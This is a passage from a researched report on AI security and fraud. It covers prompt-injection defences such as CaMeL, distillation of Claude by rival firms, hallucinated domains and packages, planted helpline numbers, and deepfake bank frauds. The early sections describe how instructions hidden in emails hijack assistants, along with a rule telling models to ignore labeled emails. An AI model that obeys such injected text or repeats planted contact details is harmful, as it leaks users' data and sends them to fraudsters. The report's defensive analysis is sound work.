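Many companies sell filters that look for malicious instructions. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. If a filter misses one message in 20 at random, a criminal who sends 14 different messages has a better than even chance of getting one through. Filters make attacks take more effort and stop careless attackers, so they are worth having as long as nobody relies on them alone.

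Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping external text separate from private text. A developer can label each email from an external sender and tell the model never to follow instructions in labeled emails, but this works only if the model complies. A stricter version excludes external emails from the assistant's material when it works on confidential files. Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot in this way after EchoLeak, though Copilot may then miss a relevant message from a customer.

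Another approach, suggested by Radware's researchers, is to compare each of the agent's actions with the user's original request and block any that doesn't fit. If a user asks for a summary of the week's emails, for example, the agent has no reason to send data to an unfamiliar website. The check works less well for broad requests, such as "deal with my inbox", which could justify almost any action.

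CaMeL, a 2025 design that Willison called "a promising new direction", splits the work between two models and doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The first model receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program that sets out every step in advance. For a request to send Bob the report he asked for, the program might find Bob's last email, extract the name of the report, fetch that report and send it to Bob. The second model reads the email and extracts the name, but can't use any tools. A malicious instruction in the email therefore can't add a step to the program.

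It could still change the name of the report, so that the program fetches a confidential file instead. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and ordinary software checks this before any data leaves. Somebody has to write the rules for those checks, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work.

Researchers can measure how much a defence reduces usefulness by giving agents the same tasks with and without it and counting how many they complete. An assistant that refuses every request would have a perfect security record, so an attack rate means little without a completion rate. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, tested usefulness on two collections of tasks and security on one of them. It found that agents under CaMeL needed extra documentation before they were reasonably useful. An ordinary agent can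 look at a tool's output before deciding how to read it, but CaMeL's first model has to write the whole program before seeing any results, so it needs an exact description of what each tool will return. The standard descriptions lacked this, so the researchers added it for every tool.

They regard this as a modest, one-time job. That is fair for a company with a fixed set of tools, but less so for people who keep adding new ones to a personal assistant. Willison similarly complains that such designs help developers but not users who combine tools themselves. CaMeL is also inherently bad at tasks whose steps depend on data it has yet to read. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever an email from the boss requests, nobody can plan the steps without reading the email.

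Willison advises users who combine their own tools to avoid having all three conditions at once. For example, one assistant could read the mailbox but not open web pages, while another could search the web but not see any private files. Carrying text between the two by hand is a nuisance, but the separation doesn't depend on a filter or on a model's judgement.

### Copying a model through its answers

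A competitor can ask an AI company's model an enormous number of ordinary questions and train its own model on the answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and it is normal when a company uses it on its own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version. When a rival does it against the owner's terms, the owner may lose intellectual property, although no customer's data leaks.

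Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's outputs. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. The questions focused on Claude's strongest abilities, such as writing code and using tools. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

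Unlike the Copilot flaws, this account describes real adversaries, but it comes from one side of a dispute. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress and saw nearly half of the traffic switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These details are specific, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying records. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the claims as allegations and places them in a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

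The size of the loss is unknown. The count of sixteen million exchanges doesn't show how much the rivals' models improved or how many customers Anthropic lost as a result. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made less than 1% of the exchanges, but a small number of well-chosen questions could still be valuable. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers in some of its exchanges, and a developer can use such grades to train another model.

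The defences differ from those against prompt injection, because each question may be harmless and Claude answers it as intended. Limits on each account don't help much, because sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of nearly identical questions. It has also tightened identity checks for the types of account that fraudsters used most, including those for education and security research, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

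## Field observations of invented and planted answers

Criminals are registering web addresses that language models also invent, but no published case shows a criminal getting an address from a model or a victim reaching such a site through a model's answer. Planted answers, which models repeat from the web, have done more visible damage. At least one traveller called a false phone number from a Google AI summary and then found fraudulent charges on his card.

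### Unit 42's search for invented addresses

The main field study of invented addresses is *Phantom Squatting*, which Unit 42 published in June 2026. Unit 42 used software to generate 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, including banks, shops and betting companies, and sent them to two small, cheap models released in April and June 2025. It ran each prompt at low, medium and high randomness. The answers contained 2.1 million different addresses.

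About 37% of the addresses led nowhere. The share was highest (43%) at the high setting but still 35% at the low one, so most of these inventions were not random errors. The percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would get a bad address, because Unit 42 designed the prompts to elicit invented addresses, ignored answers that gave no address, and counted each address once however often it appeared.

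Most of the dead addresses are also useless to a criminal. About half (49.7%) were non-existent pages on domains that somebody already owned. Another 39.5% were invented subdomains (names placed in front of an existing domain, as in shop.example.com), which only the domain's owner can create. The remaining 10.8%, about 87,630 addresses, were on domains that nobody had registered, and they made up about 4% of all the addresses the models produced.

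Unit 42's headline figure of about 250,000 unregistered domains doesn't fit this breakdown. Each address contains one registrable domain, so 87,630 addresses can contain at most 87,630 registrable domains. Unit 42 may have counted subdomains separately, but the study doesn't explain the larger figure.

The breakdown also changes which model looks more dangerous. Of the addresses produced by the model released in April, 44.6% were dead, against 27.5% for the other model. But a fifth of the other model's dead addresses were on unregistered domains, and the published shares imply that it produced roughly 55,000 such addresses, compared with 33,000 from the April model. The overall rate of dead links would therefore mislead a bank that wanted to know its exposure to hallucination squatting.

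Security databases flagged another 13,229 addresses that the models gave out (0.61%) as malicious. Two-thirds of these spread malware, and about a sixth were phishing pages. Unit 42 describes them as hallucinated, but it is unclear how many the models invented, because the addresses existed and a model can also learn an address from its training data. Some may have been legitimate sites that criminals later took over.

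### Domains registered after a model named them

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list and monitored new registrations. It describes six domains that it counts as real attacks:

| Organisation imitated | When somebody registered the domain | What Unit 42 found |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days after the models named it | Site for stealing payment and identity details |
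| National postal service | 51 days after | Malicious Android app |
| Sports betting company | 45 days after | Site for stealing logins |
| Second sports betting company | 40 days after | Similar site by the same criminal |
| Regional European bank | 35 days after | New registration of a domain that had lapsed |
| Large bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | Site for stealing company logins |

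The study's summary gives lead times of 18 to 51 days, but the shortest among the cases it describes is 23.

That shortest case is also the most detailed. On 8 March 2026, the two models produced 13 addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled the marketplace's. The domain came up even at the lowest randomness setting, which suggested that other users might get it too. On 31 March a criminal registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace to collect card numbers, bank transfers and data from identity documents. A control panel let the criminal relay victims' one-time login codes by hand. Unit 42 noticed the registration the same day.

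### Whether the criminals used a model

Unit 42 concludes that the criminal and Unit 42's own software both arrived at the marketplace's domain name through a model's predictions. Its evidence is that the criminal worked with an AI coding assistant. But the logs it describes show the assistant copying the shop's pages and building the fake site, not choosing the domain. Fraudsters were adding words like "login" to brand names long before language models existed. Models learned to name sites from people, so a person who wants a convincing address will often choose the same one a model would predict.

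The Emirati bank case is the best evidence for this simpler explanation. A criminal registered that domain on 1 April 2025, before the release of at least one of the two models. An older model could have suggested the name, but nothing indicates that one did. Unit 42 treats the case as confirmation of its theory, since models and criminals "independently converged" on the name. But if the criminal chose this name without a model's help, criminals may have chosen the names in the other cases that way too.

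Coincidence is a serious possibility because the watch list was so long. Suppose it held 80,000 names, and fraudsters register one in 10,000 such names every two months without consulting a model. Eight names on the list would then turn up in fraud by chance, and Unit 42 describes five that somebody registered after the models had named them. The true rate might be far lower, which would make five matches much less likely to be coincidence. Unit 42 doesn't give a rate for comparable names or say how many watched domains were registered in total.

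The researchers could write a control list of equally plausible addresses for the same brands, leaving out any that a model had produced, and watch both lists for the same period. If criminals registered many more names from the models' list, the models would at least be predicting some registrations that ordinary guesswork misses.

Even that wouldn't show that anyone reached the sites through a model, which hallucination squatting requires. Of the three example prompts in the marketplace case, one concerns a test system for payments and another concerns an administrator's dashboard. A software developer might ask about those, but the fake site was aimed at shoppers, who may well have arrived through text messages or advertisements. The site's visitor records might settle the question, because web servers often log which page a visitor came from. Unit 42 reports no such records and gives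 no count of victims.

Some later accounts claimed more than the study did. *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists stolen credentials as a result of the practice. The entry's text is AI-generated, and the study reported only that sites had been built to steal credentials.

Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, sells products that block such domains, so it has a reason to present the threat as large. Still, the watch list could be useful even if no criminal has ever asked a model for a name. Many filters block a domain only after someone reports it, and some of these domains went from registration to active fraud within hours. A postal service that had seen the marketplace's name on the list would have had 23 days to buy it first. It could have started with the names that both models gave at every setting.

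### Package names in use

The evidence on software packages is somewhat more direct, because registries count downloads. As a harmless test, Bar Lanyado registered an empty package called huggingface-cli. Models kept suggesting that name, although the real tool, from the AI company Hugging Face, comes in a package with a slightly longer one. *What is Slopsquatting?*, which Durnas wrote for the security company Aikido, reports that Alibaba had copied the wrong installation command into the public instructions for one of its projects. Some of the more than 30,000 downloads therefore probably came from people who had followed Alibaba's instructions without asking a model.

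The invented package name react-codeshift merges the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It first appeared on GitHub in a batch of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents, which apparently nobody had tested. Other users copied the files, and the name spread to 237 repositories and a Japanese translation. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the name in January 2026 before a criminal could.

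After that, the package was downloaded only a couple of times a day, which Durnas attributes to agents following the instructions. Most of the 237 copies were evidently not in active use. A criminal would have gained little from so few downloads, unless one of the agents had access to something valuable, such as the keys to a company's servers.

The malicious package unused-imports was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. Its name is a shortened form of eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a legitimate package. Durnas suspects hallucination squatting but acknowledges that Aikido can't prove what the attacker intended. A programmer could easily drop the first part of the name without any help from AI. Some of the downloads may have come from older projects that listed the package and reinstalled it automatically.

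Aikido identifies no victim of unused-imports, but people download the malware every week, so it has probably harmed someone. The npm registry has since placed a security hold on the name. The other two packages show only that users were exposed to a possible attack, since anyone could have registered the names but defenders did.

### Planted phone numbers

Someone who plants an answer chooses both the brand and the phone number and can publish them together on as many pages as necessary, while someone who squats on an invented name has to wait for a model to produce it again. The security company Aurascape (2025) warned about planted answers in December 2025. Gizmodo reported that scammers had got their numbers into answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results.

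Israeli researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz found planted contact details for 374 brands. The campaign they uncovered is called Dark Sourcery, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026). Its targets included Delta, Lufthansa and Emirates, the travel sites Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. Some of the call centres ask for card details, while others offer to do what the caller wants but charge much more than the real company. A caller who overpays for a flight change may never realise it was a fraud.

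Neither NEWSru.co.il nor Globes estimates how often a chatbot gives out one of these numbers, but Globes reports thousands of new malicious posts a day on government, university and social media sites. Removing a post often isn't enough, because AI systems can still find archived copies.

Landymore reports a test by the company Podqi of how often chatbots direct shoppers to fake shops. Podqi asked three chatbots ordinary shopping questions about some 151 brands, such as where to buy a brand's products and whether it ships abroad. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% made no comment and 9% warned against it. In *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, Antipov (2026) gives the total as 6,795 answers. If each chatbot gave a third of them, about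 one answer in 20 recommended a risky site.

Podqi's results are closer to what a customer would experience than anything in Unit 42's study, because Podqi used plausible questions and counted answers instead of distinct addresses. But the sites it counted as risky include sellers of counterfeit goods as well as copies of real shops, and it didn't measure how many people bought anything. Small brands fared worst, much as regional banks did in Netcraft's test. A small brand has few genuine pages, so a false one has less competition.

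### People who called or paid

Alex Rivlin, a Las Vegas estate agent, wanted to book a shuttle for a European cruise. He called a customer-service number he had found online, and fraudulent charges appeared on his credit card within 24 hours, according to Jacobs in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*. Tech Edition (2025) reports that the number came from a Google AI Overview.

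Marcia Hannon's case, in which American Express stopped a $4,500 payment, is weaker evidence about AI because Couch-Friedman says only that "Google displayed" the number Hannon called, not whether it came from an AI summary or an ordinary search result. Couch-Friedman, who helps travellers in disputes with companies, regularly hears from people who lost thousands of dollars after calling false numbers that Google recommended. Banks sometimes refund them, though less often than before. Because she is a columnist who invites complaints, her cases show that the losses are real but not how common they are.

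The same fraud also works without AI. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a traveller who lost $12,000 to a fake airline number found through a Google search, and warns about sponsored advertisements that look official. The AI summary added nothing to the losses if the same victims would have found a false number through an advertisement. It could still increase losses by replacing a page of results, which a cautious person might compare, with one confident answer. Lasker argues that people trust a number more when an AI system states it as fact and several sources appear to confirm it. That is plausible, but none of these reports compares how often people call numbers from AI summaries with how often they call numbers from lists of links.

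A criminal case in Oregon shows AI helping a fraud at a later stage, when victims tried to check the story. Prosecutors accuse Daejon Love of posing as a football player for the San Francisco 49ers and persuading women he met through dating apps to put money into fake investments. His alleged accomplice, Taylor Chan, posed as his financial adviser. The FBI alleges that the pair took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women, according to *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026).

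Love posted pictures of himself in 49ers kit. He also filmed himself appearing to sign a contract with the league, according to an FBI affidavit reported by Fortune (2026). Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to the complaint, search engines and AI "occasionally" described him as a real 49ers player because of his own posts. He also shared a screenshot of a Google AI Overview that gave his supposed position on the team.

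These are allegations, and AI can't account for the whole loss. *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, 2026) dates the scheme from February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Love may not have been trying to influence AI systems at first, since his posts would have impressed the women directly. But the case exposes a weakness in the usual advice to check a stranger's claims online. Women who checked could find his own claims repeated by a source that seemed independent. The league or the team could have given them a reliable answer, as both later did when investigators asked.

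### Why planted answers have clearer victims

Planted answers leave better evidence than invented ones. A planted page lists a real company's name beside a phone number the company doesn't own, which is hard to explain innocently. The page may also survive in an archive after the criminal has disconnected the phone. A model may not repeat an invented web address when asked again, and someone may register a plausible domain for many reasons. Even when the site at that address is plainly fraudulent, nothing on the page shows whether visitors came from a chatbot, an advertisement or a text message.

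Victims of planted phone numbers are also more likely to know what happened. They remember searching for the number and speaking to somebody, and the charge appears on a card statement soon afterwards. A programmer who installs a malicious package may notice nothing while it copies passwords, and months later would struggle to connect a break-in with a coding assistant's suggestion. The lack of known victims of hallucination squatting is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

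Still, criminals probably prefer planted answers at present. Fake helplines were an established business before chatbots, with call centres and ways to take payments. Getting the same phone numbers into AI answers costs little extra and can catch anyone who asks for a popular airline's helpline.

### Replies from Google, OpenAI and the brands

Google told the Israeli researchers that misleading AI output was "out of scope" for its reward programme. That is defensible as a rule about the programme, which pays for flaws that let somebody break into Google's systems, because this case involved no break-in. According to Tech Edition, Google had acknowledged the problem of misleading output by October 2025 and was working to remove unreliable entries from AI Overviews. A year later, Couch-Friedman found Google's summaries still presenting scam call centres as official helplines.

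OpenAI replied that the findings were "not reproducible", but a rare error often won't recur when someone repeats the question. Suppose a chatbot gives a planted number in 5% of its answers to a question. An examiner who asks ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it, yet if 10,000 customers ask, about 500 will get the fraudster's number. Researchers could avoid the dispute by reporting how many answers out of several hundred contained the number and which pages the chatbot cited. A company could then check the rate instead of trying to reproduce a single answer.

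Most of the imitated companies that the researchers contacted also declined to act, Globes reports, because nobody had breached their own systems. But companies can help prevent this fraud, as Swiss could have done with a working phone line. The researchers advise customers to confirm a number on the company's official website. Hannon had tried the official channels first, but the number on her tickets was disconnected and the website's chat showed 47 people ahead of her. She waited for more than an hour without moving up the queue, then searched Google and reached the fraudster, who answered immediately.

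## Case reports and loss statistics for fraud by mimicry

Like people who call a planted phone number, victims of fraud by mimicry usually know when they paid, how much and to which account. Investigators find it much harder to show that the voice or picture that deceived the victim came from an AI system.

### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026, fraudsters got Fideuram, an Italian private bank, to send about €95 million abroad. Fideuram belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank, and manages about €450 billion. The newspaper Corriere della Sera revealed the fraud in September. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the most detailed account, which follows a seizure decree from the Court of Milan.

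On 23 February, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. It didn't come from the number Molesini had for Messina, but its details and familiar tone convinced him. The sender said that Intesa was urgently buying a foreign bank, and that the payments had to go through Fideuram to keep the deal secret. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) reports a different excuse, that technical problems stopped Intesa from paying directly. It adds that a request for nearly €100 million was normal for such a deal and well within Fideuram's means.

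Molesini then took a phone call from a man who said he was Paolo Nastasi, the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. Molesini knew Nastasi and thought he recognised his voice. The caller asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent a power of attorney that Intesa's leaders had apparently signed. Eleven payment instructions followed on the firm's headed paper.

The fraudsters had also prepared the person who would make the payments. Fideuram's head of finance and treasury received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a chief executive, telling him that Molesini would soon ask for urgent and confidential transfers. When Molesini asked for them, the request seemed to confirm the message.

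The money left in eleven transfers over three days. The decree's figures, as Williams reports them, give this breakdown:

| Recipients | Dates | Transfers | Sent | Returned or frozen | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese companies | 23 and 24 February | 7 | €52.6 million | €13.1 million | €39.5 million |
| Company with an account in Hong Kong | 25 February | 4 | €42.6 million | €42.6 million | none |

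Everything still missing therefore comes from the first two days. On 25 February, Banco BPI, the Portuguese bank that held some of the money, warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. The warning came in time to recover the payments made that day, but most of the earlier money had already moved through other accounts and into cryptocurrency. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) credits Fideuram's internal controls with raising the alarm. Both versions may be right, since a warning from another bank could have triggered those controls.

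Press reports put the missing amount at €36 million. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) adds that roughly €53 million was recovered, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. The decree's figures have no such gap, so €39.5 million is probably the better estimate.

Molesini resigned in March for what the bank called personal reasons, and he is not under investigation. The only suspect named in the decree is a 48-year-old Israeli. Investigators traced at least $4,260 in cryptocurrency to an online casino account in his name, but they have not yet established whether he controlled the account or what part he played.

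### Where the checks failed

Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment to Reuters, so outsiders don't know which written rules applied to these payments. The sequence of events still shows where a simple check would probably have exposed the fraud:

| Step | What the victim relied on | Check that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Message from the false Messina | Familiar tone and inside knowledge | Calling Messina on his known number |
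| Call from the false Nastasi | A familiar voice | Ringing the law firm's switchboard |
| Power of attorney | Signatures and headed paper | Asking Intesa's legal department |
| Message to the head of finance | Two requests that agreed with each other | Asking the chief executive directly |
| First transfer, of €4.98 million | The chairman's authority | Holding a large payment to a new payee until somebody had confirmed it |
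| Ten further transfers | The success of the first | Reviewing the whole series before sending more |

The fourth and most instructive failure was that both people involved had heard about the deal from the fraudsters, so their agreement proved nothing. Companies commonly require two people to approve a large payment, assuming that a fraudster will fool only one of them. A second approver protects a company only by confirming the request through a channel the fraudsters don't control. That was harder here because the head of finance would have had to question his own chairman.

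A single call to the real Messina after the first transfer would have limited the loss to about €5 million. Delay alone would not have been enough. Banco BPI became suspicious because of money that had already arrived, so if Fideuram had sent the payments two days later, the warning would also have come two days later.

### How much the cloned voice mattered

The evidence that the voice was cloned is weaker than the headlines suggest. Reuters attributes the claim to two unnamed sources, while Il Post and il Giornale follow Corriere della Sera's reconstruction. None of the three describes a recording of the call or a technical examination of one. The real Nastasi knew nothing about the deal, so somebody must have impersonated him, but a talented human mimic could have done so. Molesini's recognition of the voice doesn't settle the question, since listeners in experiments often mistake clones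 for the real person. Voice cloning is still the most likely explanation, because Nastasi is a prominent lawyer and, as Il Post points out, recordings of such people are easy to find online.

il Giornale considers the cloned voice a step up from earlier frauds against Italian companies, which cost the gambling company Sisal €5.5 million and the engineering group Maire Tecnimont €18 million. It probably did help, because it came from someone Molesini knew and seemed to confirm a message from an unfamiliar number. But the fraudsters also used text messages, forged documents and a plausible story, none of which requires AI. Williams reports that a man with the suspect's name received a 43-month sentence in the United States in 2018. He had belonged to a ring whose members posed as executives and got employees to send money for "secret" takeovers. That doesn't prove he is the same man or that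 he is guilty in Milan, but it shows that the same story worked before convincing voice clones were widely available.

Prosecutors in Milan are investigating two more bank frauds that involved cloned voices, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026). In May 2026, a manager at one bank authorised payments of about €24 million. The money passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain, and the authorities recovered some of it in Barcelona. A smaller bank lost about €2 million and got part of it back from Croatia. So far, nothing connects the three investigations.

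In 2025, the businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million abroad after hearing what he took to be the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto. The caller asked for the money to free two invented hostages. Prosecutors recovered almost all of the money.

In 2024, fraudsters used a fake video conference to steal about $25 million from Arup, a British engineering company. According to Il Post (though it calls the victim a financial institution), an employee in Hong Kong distrusted a first message about a confidential transaction, but then joined a video conference in which a fake chief financial officer confirmed it. The other colleagues on the call were also fake, and Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had made them from existing recordings. The employee sent the money in 15 transfers and discovered the fraud when he contacted head office. As at Fideuram, the fraudsters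 arranged a second contact that removed the victim's doubts.

### False customers at a bank's remote checks

The fraudsters who targeted Arup had to deceive a person, but someone who opens a bank account from home may deal only with software that compares the photograph on an identity document with a face on camera. A criminal can try to pass as a real person using stolen details, or create a synthetic identity, which is partly or entirely invented.

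FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert about deepfake fraud in November 2024. Banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly forged identity documents. Some criminals had managed to open accounts, which they used to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. Banks often discovered the forgery when they rechecked a customer's documents. In some cases, a search for matching images could trace the photograph to an online gallery of AI-generated faces, which is strong evidence of forgery.

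In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a case in which criminals had used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and 54 applications for bank accounts. The police said the criminals had used deepfakes of the cards' owners to fool facial recognition at least 20 times. Each stolen identity had a real owner who might eventually receive a demand for repayment. When the borrower is wholly invented, nobody receives the demand, and the bank may write off the loan as an ordinary bad debt without learning that the borrower didn't exist.

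Employers face a similar problem with job applicants. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* describes online interviews in which an applicant's lips didn't match the words, or a cough could be heard but not seen. These mismatches are reasonable grounds for suspicion, though a poor connection can also cause them. The FBI says that such applicants generally seem to want access to a company's private network, not the salary, so the direct losses are small.

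### Property, insurance claims and fake AI products

Criminals also sell land by posing as its owner. Vacant plots suit them because no occupant will ask why a buyer has come to look around. In Florida in 2024, a title company, which checks ownership and handles the money in a sale, became suspicious of the supposed owner of a vacant lot and insisted on a video call. A woman appeared but didn't respond to questions, and her face turned out to be that of a missing person who wasn't the owner. The company stopped the sale. The case is better evidence of impersonation than of AI, because a looped video of the missing woman would have looked much the same as an AI-generated one.

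Forged damage photographs are also hard to attribute to generative AI. In an example the insurer Allianz UK gave in 2024, someone took a picture of a tradesman's van from social media, added damage to the bumper and submitted it with a repair bill of more than £1,000. Finding the undamaged original proves that the claimant altered the picture, but not which software he used. Allianz calls such pictures "shallowfakes" because ordinary editing programs are enough to make them. It also reported that cases of manipulated images and documents had risen by 300% in a year. That figure covers every kind of digital editing, so it doesn't measure fraud with generative AI specifically, although image generators have made such pictures easier to produce.

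A fake AI product may contain no AI. In May 2025, Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that criminals had set up websites posing as well-known AI video generators and advertised them on Facebook and LinkedIn. Visitors typed in a description of a video, and whatever they asked for, the site offered them a file containing malware that stole passwords, card details and the cookies that keep users logged in to websites. Mandiant examined about 120 of the advertisements and found that they had reached more than 2.3 million users in the European Union. That is the number of people who may have seen the advertisements, and only some of them would have downloaded anything.

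Investigators could establish the facts fairly easily here because they had the malware and could watch what it did. With a cloned voice, the evidence usually disappears when the call ends. To check afterwards whether a caller's voice was synthetic, a company needs a recording, and even then current automatic detectors may give the wrong answer.

### What the FBI counts

The most useful official statistics come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online crime from the public. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints with total losses of $20.877 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. The average loss was about $39,900 for a complaint that mentioned AI and $20,699 for all complaints.

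It would be easy to conclude that AI makes a fraud twice as profitable, but most of the difference comes from the kinds of fraud involved. Investment fraud causes very large losses with or without AI, and it makes up a much larger share of the AI complaints:

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Losses in all complaints | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
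| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,648.6 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,046.6 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $2,134.7 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | $929.3 million | 2.0% |
| Real estate | 115 | $2.7 million | $275.1 million | 1.0% |
| Identity theft | 460 | $1.6 million | $185.8 million | 0.9% |
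| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Excluding investment fraud from both groups almost removes the gap. Among complaints that the FBI assigned to another type of crime, the average loss was about $18,200 when the complaint mentioned AI and $16,700 overall. The comparison is imperfect because the tables give no type for about 40% of the AI complaints, or for about a quarter of all complaints. Still, it gives little reason to think that AI doubles the loss per victim. AI could increase total losses by letting criminals approach more people, as the FBI believes it does in investment scams, where fraudsters use it to generate thousands of conversations.

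Business email compromise is the category closest to the Fideuram and Arup cases. Despite the name, it also covers fraud by phone and in virtual meetings, as long as the aim is an unauthorised transfer of a company's money. Losses from American complaints in this category that mentioned AI totalled $30 million for the whole year. Reuters puts the amount taken from Fideuram alone at $108 million, more than three times that total. A single fraud of that size could greatly change the annual figure, so yearly changes may be a poor guide to how common these frauds are.

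"Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, get a lot of publicity, but victims reported losing just over $5 million to them in 2025, less than 1% of the total losses reported for AI-related fraud.

Complainants aged 60 and over filed 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but reported $352 million in losses, or 39% of the total. Their average loss was about $112,000. Some complainants don't give an age, so the true share could be higher. Older people also have more savings to lose, and they account for a similar 37% of losses across all crimes, so these figures don't show that they are easier to deceive with AI.

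### Why the count can err both ways

The FBI marks a complaint as related to AI if it mentions AI, and does not require a recording, a fake image or an expert's opinion. Victims of a convincing voice clone may never suspect AI, so their complaints will not mention it. Other victims may blame AI when the caller was a human con artist, perhaps because they have read about voice cloning and cannot otherwise explain how a stranger sounded like their grandson.

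A complaint can also mention AI when the fraudster used none. Someone who put savings into a non-existent "AI trading robot" would probably mention it, although the fraud may have needed only a website and a persuasive salesman. The FBI doesn't say how many complaints are like this. The number could matter, because investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI losses.

Complaints that miss the use of AI could easily outnumber those that wrongly report it, because 44 complaints don't mention AI for every one that does. Suppose that half of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI were wrong about it, and that one in 50 of the other 986,000 involved AI that the victim hadn't noticed. Correcting the first error would remove about 11,000 cases and correcting the second would add nearly 20,000, so the true number would be about 31,000. Nobody has measured either error, and with different assumptions the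 true number could be well below the published one.

The FBI argues that the errors consistently understate AI's role. Losses in investment complaints that mentioned AI came to $632 million, compared with more than $8 billion for all investment complaints, and the FBI takes this as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from those figures, because the gap would be the same if every victim had identified AI correctly and most investment frauds hadn't used it.

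The FBI's tables differ slightly on complaints that involved both AI and cryptocurrency. The chapter on AI lists 7,623 complaints with losses of $659 million, while the chapter on cryptocurrency lists 8,712 complaints and $742 million for what appears to be the same group. By both counts, most of the money lost in AI complaints was connected with cryptocurrency, but the discrepancy is a reason not to read much into small changes.

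It is too early to identify a trend in the FBI's figures. According to its tables for older complainants, the FBI didn't record mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024, so 2025 is the starting point. If the 2026 figure is higher, part of the rise may reflect greater awareness of AI among victims.

### Estimates and surveys

Many fraud victims never report it, and some organisations try to correct for this. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) relays a Consumer Federation of America estimate that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million. The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's $20.9 billion. The federation builds on the FBI's data and seems to have multiplied both figures by the same factor, so its estimate for AI-enabled fraud is not independent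 evidence of a much larger problem.

Some fraud goes unreported, so some upward correction is reasonable. But a uniform factor assumes that victims of AI fraud report it exactly as often as other victims do, and it carries over every mistake about whether AI was involved. The $148 billion total already includes the $6.3 billion, because the FBI applies its AI label to cases across its types of crime. The two figures therefore shouldn't be added together, even though beSpacific says that AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion.

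Surveys can reach people who didn't complain, but their results depend heavily on the question. In 2023, McAfee, which sells security software, surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries on voice-cloning scams. A quarter said they had experienced one or knew somebody who had, but only 10% said it had happened to them. One victim with twenty friends can produce twenty-one positive answers, so the 25% figure is a poor measure of how many people criminals targeted. The respondents also had to judge for themselves whether a voice was a clone, which people do poorly even in a quiet test.

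Surveys of companies have a different weakness. In 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner reported a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 62% of whom said their organisation had faced a deepfake attack in the past year. That percentage counts an attack that a clerk recognised and ignored the same as Arup's $25 million loss. Large companies also have more employees who might receive a suspicious call, so a high share of organisations can face attacks even if the risk to each worker is low. Gartner sells advice to the people it surveyed, and they may want bigger security budgets, though that doesn't mean their answers are false.

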